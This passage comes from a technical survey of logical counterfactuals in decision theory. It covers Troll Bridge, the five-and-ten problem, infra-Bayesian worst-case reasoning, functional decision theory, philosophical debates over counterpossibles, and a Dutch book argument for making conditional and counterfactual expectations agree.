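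Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations at Troll Bridge both start at 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument begins by supposing that PA proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. In that case the agent would cross because it expected to gain, so the troll would leave it alone and it would get 10. PA can therefore no longer prove that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10. Without that step, PA has no proof that crossing yields −10, and the two expectations continue to agree.

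With the two bills, a supposed proof that the ten is worth nothing would likewise leave the estimate for the ten at $10. But Demski had not worked out how to construct that estimate. The estimates should come to match the conditional ones as the agent learns, without a rule that forces them to match at every moment. In a later discussion, Demski conceded that if the agent learns through a market, as a logical inductor does, a bad initial distribution of wealth among the traders could again make it refuse to cross. The proposal allows a rational agent to cross, but doesn't show that refusing is irrational.

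*Counterfactual Induction* also replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with values based on proof length. According to the post, a logical inductor learns to recognise kinds of statement that turn out false and gives them almost no probability long before it refutes them. Traders can then very cheaply distort any probability conditional on such a statement. A claim must get a low proof-length value if, given the supposition, it is much easier to refute than the supposition itself.

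Suppose an agent takes the five. Given that it takes the ten, "U() = 0" can be refuted in a line or two from the code of U(), but refuting "the agent takes the ten" requires following the agent's whole search. So "U() = 0" gets a value near 0, and its negation gets a value near 1, because the two must add up to 1.

The same rule gives the wrong answer in Eisenstat's problem with a limited search. If we assume that the agent takes action 1, the Löbian argument gives a short refutation of "U() = 10", while any refutation of the assumption itself is too long for the search to find. The rule therefore assigns a value near 0 to the claim that action 1 yields 10. The post gives no rule for choosing actions, but an agent that relied on these values would reject the better action.

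### Worst cases over several predictions

The last approach allows the agent to be uncertain about its own action in a way that no single probability can express. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel (Filan, 2021). The framework modifies Bayesian decision theory for environments that may be able to simulate what the agent will do. The agent can have a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges an action by the worst result that any of them predicts.

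The framework also changes what happens when the agent supposes that it takes an action. Ordinary conditioning throws away all the cases in which it does something else. Here those cases count as if they had brought the highest possible utility. With utilities between 0 and 1, each distribution gives action a this score:

(expected utility from the cases where the agent takes a) + (probability that it does not take a)

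The value of a is the lowest score that any distribution in the set gives it.

An infra-Bayesian version of the two-path example shows the effect. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, but an agent that changes direction because of a cosmic ray gets 0. There are several ways to describe the problem:

| Distributions in the set | Value of left | Value of right | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
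| 99.9% left, 0.1% right after a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| certainly left; certainly right after a ray | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| 99.9% left, 0.1% right after a ray; 99.9% right, 0.1% left after a ray | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

In the first row, the agent goes right *because* it expects not to. This is like the chicken rule, except that it applies to actions that are merely unlikely. An agent following such a rule might launch nuclear weapons because it was nearly certain it never would. The remedy is to include at least one distribution in which the agent probably takes the action, as the other two rows do. In the second row, going right actually brings the ray, so going left is correct. In the third, the agent may choose either path and the ray is rare.

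The five-and-ten problem works the same way. Let $20 be worth 1, so the five is worth 0.25 and the ten 0.5. In the first distribution, the agent takes the five and gets $5. In the second, it takes the ten and gets $10. The five scores 0.25 under the first distribution and 1 under the second, while the ten scores 1 and 0.5. The agent compares the lower score for each action, 0.25 and 0.5, and takes the ten. If it instead got nothing for taking the ten in the second distribution, it would take the five. The method prevents the agent from rejecting an action just because it is unlikely, but it relies on a correct description of what each action leads to.

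The infra-Bayesian rule gives the highest utility to a supposition that contradicts what the agent believes. Similarly, in the best-first search of modal UDT, an action that PA rules out provably leads to the best outcome. Modal UDT is a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor needs only two distributions, one in which the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box and it does, and one in which the predictor expects it to take both and it does. The worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also discusses Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that may be imperfect, and argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent how the parts of the problem depend on one another.

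*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a more conventional Bayesian approach. Its agent has one probability distribution over universes that include the agent itself. The agent learns from its own actions as well as its observations, so an action can change its beliefs about its environment as well as about itself. This makes sense for an agent that is part of the world, but it also allows the kind of inference that misled the agent choosing between two paths, for which going right was evidence of a cosmic ray.

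Infra-Bayesian agents are hard to test on Troll Bridge because Demski's version requires an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it proves and 0 to whatever it refutes, which they don't do. Kosoy asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for that reason. Demski had none and didn't claim that one existed. The obvious way to adapt the problem to these agents is to have the troll punish exploration, but Demski considered that too different from the original to be interesting.

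Demski thought it quite plausible that such an agent would cross safely, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it off the bridge. But this wouldn't explain how an agent that reasons logically *should* think about crossing. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be.

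## Since 2015: what "if I did otherwise" should mean

In the two-bill problem, everyone agrees on what the rejected bill was worth, so a designer can test a repair by checking whether the agent finds that value. Eisenstat's problem has no agreed answer to check against. PA proves that the better action would have yielded 0, but intuitively it would have yielded 10, and whether the agent has reasoned badly depends on which answer is right. Some researchers have looked for a theory to settle such cases. Others think the agent's own probabilities settle them, or that there is no right answer.

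### Suppositions that contradict logic

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact definition of the best available decision, even if no computer could ever apply it. They argued that without one, it is hard to justify much confidence in a practical shortcut. For a deterministic agent, the definition has to cover what would happen if the agent's program returned something it does not return. Philosophers call a counterfactual like this, with an impossible "if" clause, a counterpossible.

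Some counterpossibles seem clear enough. For example, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That would still seem true even if someone proved that some of these problems are not quick to solve.

Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt uses a causal diagram with an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an action, one sets that node to that action and updates everything that depends on it. But, as with the substitution method, someone has to find every place where the algorithm runs. The diagram must also cover partial copies, such as an opponent that makes the agent's move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Nobody had a rule for how the change should affect algorithms that don't refer to the agent but tend to produce the same output.

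Their second attempt is the best-outcome-first proof search of modal UDT, which needs no diagram. It chooses well for the agent that runs it, at least where PA can prove the results of the actions, but it can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always returns Low. An observer uses the search to find out what the program's best action would have been. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search checks Med before High, it outputs Med as the best action.

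Slepnev had warned in 2010 of failures like this in reasoning about other agents. Because of such failures, Soares and Fallenstein doubted that logical implication was the right way to formalise counterpossibles. They also conceded that a satisfactory general method might not exist.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), explicitly depends on such a method. An agent using the theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. It imagines the output changing, along with everything that depends on it, and holds the rest of the world fixed.

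The relevant dependence is "subjunctive dependence", which connects systems that compute the same function, such as a calculator on Mars and another on Venus. If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the other's color. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so the prediction changes along with the imagined output. In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion computes nothing about the agent's choice, so it stays the same whichever choice the agent imagines. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the Smoking Lesion.

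*Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, applies functional decision theory to another old puzzle. Death tells someone in Damascus that he will come for them tomorrow in the city already listed in his reliable appointment book. They can stay, or spend an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, the surer they are that they will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. An agent using functional decision theory reasons that the book will match its decision either way, so it stays and avoids the exhausting night.

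The theory would also give the right answer with the two bills if the agent had the right counterfactuals. But Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They considered avoiding the problem by having the agent imagine using a different decision function, instead of imagining a different output from its own. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine that function behaving like the other one.

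Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison supports them only partly, because the mathematicians don't know which statement is impossible, while spurious proofs are a danger mainly to agents that can work out which of their actions are impossible.

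In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. In the phrase "if my decision algorithm recommended one box", "my decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, in which case the supposition may be mathematically impossible. It can also refer to whatever algorithm the agent has in the imagined situation, much as "the tallest person in the room" picks out different people in different rooms. Under the second reading, the agent supposes only that it has a different algorithm, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this is enough to support functional decision theory's advice about Newcomb's problem, the Smoking Lesion and Death in Damascus, and that it suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

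It does not help an agent that is certain of its own algorithm and stays certain when it supposes that it acts otherwise. Kocurek grants that artificial agents with access to their source code may be like this, and these are also the agents for which the five-and-ten problem arises.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

In the standard semantics of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, no such worlds exist, so the conditional is vacuously true. *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek's survey of the debate, quotes Lewis's defence of this result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" So for an agent whose code determines that it takes the ten, every claim about what would happen if that code returned "five" is true, which is the same useless result that the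 material conditional gives.

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the standard view that all counterpossibles are true. One of his arguments starts from a principle that is hard to reject: if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. If A is impossible, it could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. By the principle, B would therefore hold if A did.

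The usual objection to the standard view is that many counterfactuals whose "if" clause is impossible seem plainly false. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. Almost anyone would say that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. On the standard view that is true, but it is also true that they would have cared.

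Williamson blames the rule of thumb that "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are incompatible, which is reliable only when A is possible. According to Kocurek's survey, he compares such cases with "every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true in classical logic because there are no golden mountains.

The survey also includes an argument of Williamson's that closely resembles a spurious proof. Someone answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" and then says, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer." Williamson argues that this statement is true, although it sounds false. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. Someone with no right answers would then have one. Opponents reply that ordinary arithmetic need not still hold when we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13. As in Drescher's example of A6 and A7, the disagreement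 is about which facts to keep.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against the standard view from computability theory instead of intuition. The argument concerns three tasks that no algorithm can perform:

- the validity problem, deciding which sentences of a standard logic are valid
- the halting problem, deciding which programs halt
- arithmetical truth, deciding which statements of arithmetic are true

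If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, but still none could decide arithmetical truth. Computability theorists show this by giving an imaginary machine an "oracle", a store of correct answers about validity. The machine can use those answers to solve the halting problem, but not to decide every arithmetical statement.

Both conditionals begin with an impossibility, because algorithms are abstract objects and one that doesn't exist could not have existed. According to Jenny, mathematicians mean such counterfactuals when they say that one problem is reducible to another. If they were all true, every problem without an algorithm would be reducible to every other, and the field would have nothing to study. A defender of the standard view could answer that the counterfactuals are only a teaching aid and that the theorems about oracles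 cover everything that matters. Kocurek's survey finds the debate as a whole inconclusive.

If Williamson were right, the agent couldn't use the English phrase "if I took the five" to rank its options, and it would still need some other way to rank them.

### Why a semantics does not choose an action

Most philosophers who think that some counterpossibles are false add impossible worlds to the standard account. The counterpossible "if A were true, B would be true" then holds if B is true in the worlds most similar to ours, possible or impossible, where A is true. This allows different answers for different actions, but someone still has to decide which impossible worlds are most similar to ours.

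Eisenstat's problem shows how much depends on which impossible world counts as closer. In one, the agent takes action 1, PA is still consistent, and the agent gets 10. In another, its action still follows from a successful proof search, so PA is inconsistent and it gets 0. The semantics works equally well with either ranking. The mathematics of oracles provides the ranking in Jenny's examples, but no comparable theory exists for what arbitrary programs would do if one of them returned a different value.

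The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a further problem for an agent that weighs probabilities. Under the supposition "A and not A", both A and its negation seem to have probability 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" has two uses. The agent's own "not" may behave strangely under the supposition, but the theorist who describes the agent states the laws of probability with the classical "not", so the laws still hold.

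Kocurek holds that supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that express it. An agent can evaluate a counterpossible by considering other interpretations that make its "if" clause true. But there are a vast number of these, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context, so Kocurek accepts that the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which rankings of worlds bring them the most utility. However, they would learn only from the actions they take, so if a wrong ranking kept them from taking an action, they might not discover the error.

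One participant in a MIRI summer programme had hoped to solve the problem with a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The participant concluded that even a logic that allowed exactly the right inferences would be ad hoc without an account of what the counterfactuals mean.

### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski places a condition on the agent's estimates without first asking what makes them true. In 2020 Demski published a revised argument that an agent's conditional expectation for an action should equal the counterfactual expectation it acts on, because otherwise someone can build a Dutch book against the agent, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

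In an example with invented numbers, an agent thinks there is a 25% chance it will take an action. Its conditional expectation for the action is $6 and its counterfactual expectation is $10.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet for 20 cents. If the agent takes the action, the bet pays $10 minus whatever the action yields. Otherwise it pays nothing.
2. The agent is betting ahead of time, so it uses its ordinary conditional expectation. The bet is worth 0.25 × ($10 − $6) = $1, and the agent buys it.
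3. At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 10 cents.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectation. If it takes the action, it expects $10, so the bet will pay $10 − $10 = $0. If it does anything else, the bet also pays nothing.
5. The agent therefore sells the bet whichever action it takes, and it has lost 10 cents.

If the counterfactual expectation is the lower of the two, the bookmaker reverses the bet. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do, and the agent learns nothing between the two offers. The sums can be small enough not to affect the main decision.

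Oesterheld and Conitzer's journal article *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) makes a related argument. It describes a single choice in which a causal decision theorist accepts an expected loss, then extends the example to a Dutch book with bets made at different times.

One reader objected that the argument fails if the agent's uncertainty comes only from forced exploration. Such an agent sells the bet when it acts by choice, but keeps the bet and can collect when the exploration rule forces the action, so it has no guaranteed loss. Demski accepted this about the agent but replied that a decision theory should give good advice to any agent, and this theory still recommends selling.

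A more serious limit, which Demski acknowledges, is that the argument applies only to actions with a probability above zero. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, a bet on that action is worthless to it, so the bookmaker can't sell it. The argument therefore doesn't cover the agents most exposed to spurious counterfactuals, which are those that have already proved what they will do. Demski thinks that realistic agents mostly don't know their choices with certainty.

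When an action is merely very unlikely, an agent loses little by having conditional and counterfactual expectations that disagree. In the earlier example of the two paths, the agent goes right one time in a million and then gets −100, so its conditional expectation for going right is −100. Suppose its counterfactual expectation is the correct 10. A bet on the difference would lose it an average of 0.000001 × 110, or about a hundredth of a cent if the payoffs are in dollars. The agent could avoid that loss by lowering its counterfactual expectation to −100, but this would make its decision worse. The Dutch book shows that the two expectations should agree, but not which of them to change.

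### Equal in practice, different under a supposition

Agents that compute their counterfactual expectations from conditional expectations refuse to cross at Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore tries to keep the two equal without deriving one from the other. They could then still differ inside the Löbian argument, and that difference would block the argument.

The proposal combines two views that Demski rejects individually. On the inferential view, supposing an action is the same as learning that one takes it. This makes the expectations equal by definition and leads to the failure at the bridge. On the subjective view, counterfactual beliefs resemble probabilities. The laws of probability require a person's beliefs about tomorrow's weather to be consistent with each other, but don't determine what those beliefs should be. Similarly, there may be only a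 few rules for rational counterfactual beliefs, and no correct procedure for imagining that a program returned something else.

Demski credits the subjective view to Eisenstat and describes a very permissive version. Its one basic rule is that if the agent believes B would follow from an action and then takes the action, B must be true. An agent that follows this rule can cross the bridge. It can also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem without breaking any rule, and Demski's example suggests that it might never change its mind through experience.

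In that example, the agent plays repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Under the *physical* hypothesis, the agent's choice does not affect the prediction. Under the *logical* hypothesis, the prediction always matches the choice. The agent learns through a market, as a logical inductor does, with some traders backing each hypothesis.

| Agent's chance of taking one box | Physical hypothesis: one box / both | Logical hypothesis: one box / both |
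|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 / $1 | $10 / $1 |
| 50% | $5 / $6 | $10 / $1 |
| 100% | $10 / $11 | $10 / $1 |

Suppose the chance is 50%, and the agent takes one box and gets $10. The logical hypothesis was right and the physical one was $5 too low, so the agent should apparently learn something. But the market also holds bets on what the agent would have earned by taking *both* boxes. Traders who back the physical hypothesis now know that the predictor put $10 in the box, so they raise their estimate for taking both boxes from $6 to $11. If they control most of the money, the price rises too, and the traders who bet on $1 lose. No later observation can show what taking both boxes would have earned in that round.

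Ordinary conditional bets avoid this because the market refunds them when the condition turns out false. But they also respond to proofs, so an agent that relied on them would fail at the bridge. Demski wants refundable bets that a proof does not automatically settle, but has not shown how to construct them. One reader also questioned whether the physical hypothesis could survive in such a market, and Demski had no proof that it could.

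Even if the construction works, equality has a drawback. When a predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose, the agent's own knowledge makes the prediction irrelevant as evidence. Its conditional expectations then favour taking both boxes, so its counterfactual expectations must too. Demski calls equality almost the most boring possible answer, because cases such as counterfactual mugging would still need a theory of how to choose a policy.

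### A different program instead of impossible arithmetic

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor (2020) argues that the search for impossible worlds rests on a mistake. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. The robot still feels that it could have taken Y. To make sense of this, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y, but any such world contradicts mathematics, and reasoning about it must eventually reach the contradiction.

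One response, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so several actions are open from its point of view, and it can choose by working out what follows from each. Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about the other actions become vacuous. An observer who has already simulated the robot can't use them either, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision. Soares and Fallenstein's observer of the program that always returns Low has this problem. Nonrealism doesn't protect the robot from spurious counterfactuals, because the robot may become sure of its action before it acts.

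Taylor held this view until shortly before writing the post, but came to prefer another. In the newer view, if the robot had taken Y after seeing its code, it would have had a different policy (a rule for turning observations into actions). The same code can't implement two policies, so its code would not have been A. The robot would have seen some other program, B, and this situation doesn't contradict mathematics.

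This also blocks the usual spurious proof, which starts from the fact that code A outputs X. An agent that supposes it took Y no longer supposes that it runs A, so the proof doesn't apply. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. But the supposition does imply a different past, in which something led the programmers to write B instead of A.

Demski objected in the comments that worlds with different programmers might differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and left has always paid 10 and right 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where this history is a rare accident and right usually pays 100, in which case the agent would go right. Demski suggested, in a rough sketch, that this could keep happening. If a tenth of the imagined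 worlds were far richer than the real one, the agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

Taylor answered that the alternative is stranger still, because a program known to maximise its payoff would have to pick the smaller one. It is more natural to infer that the program was not a pure maximiser. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail. The danger is similar to the one in the two-paths example, where going right implied cosmic-ray damage and everything that came with it.

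Another reader suggested changing the code as little as possible, so that the imagined program is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea. This change keeps the agent away from the strange worlds, but at Troll Bridge a troll could treat the exception as a bad reason for crossing. Taylor agreed that the theory doesn't yet determine which other program to imagine.

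### Choosing what to forget

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) also insists on consistent worlds but reaches them by removing information. Leong separates *decision* counterfactuals, which change the action and leave the past alone, from *raw* counterfactuals, which describe a world that is coherent throughout. If someone who betrays in the Prisoner's Dilemma imagines cooperating, the decision counterfactual describes a person who is a betrayer up to the last moment and then inexplicably cooperates. This approximation is often good enough, but it fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examined the agent before the choice, and a different choice requires the agent to have been different then.

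An agent that knows everything about itself has only one raw counterfactual left, so it has nothing to choose between. Leong proposes that the agent forget some of what it knows. In the example of the two bills, it sets aside the fact that it maximises utility and remembers only that it takes the five with some probability *p* and the ten otherwise. Every value of *p* describes a consistent agent, and the best of these agents has *p* = 0. The agent needs neither exploration nor the chicken rule, which Leong regards as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten.

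The agent can also forget too much. In one of Leong's examples, taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets how it makes decisions, it can't tell which of the later sums it would take, so neither option in the first choice has a definite value. Leong suggests evaluating policies that cover all the choices together.

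Leong describes the work as mainly informal and has no general rule for what to erase. In the example of the bills, it is easy to see that the agent should forget its own motives and remember the value of the money, but that is because we already know the answer. In the discussion of Taylor's post, Leong argued that there may be several reasonable kinds of counterfactual, and that social convention partly determines which ones people accept.

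For a related reason, one forum contributor doubts that anyone will find a complete theory. An agent's decision can affect others who have only a rough or mistaken idea of the agent, or who are thinking about a similar but different one. There may be no answer to how much the decision controls their guesses that is independent of how humans think about such cases. The contributor suggested identifying the situations where decision theory is mostly clear, and keeping the world in those situations until there is a more general theory.
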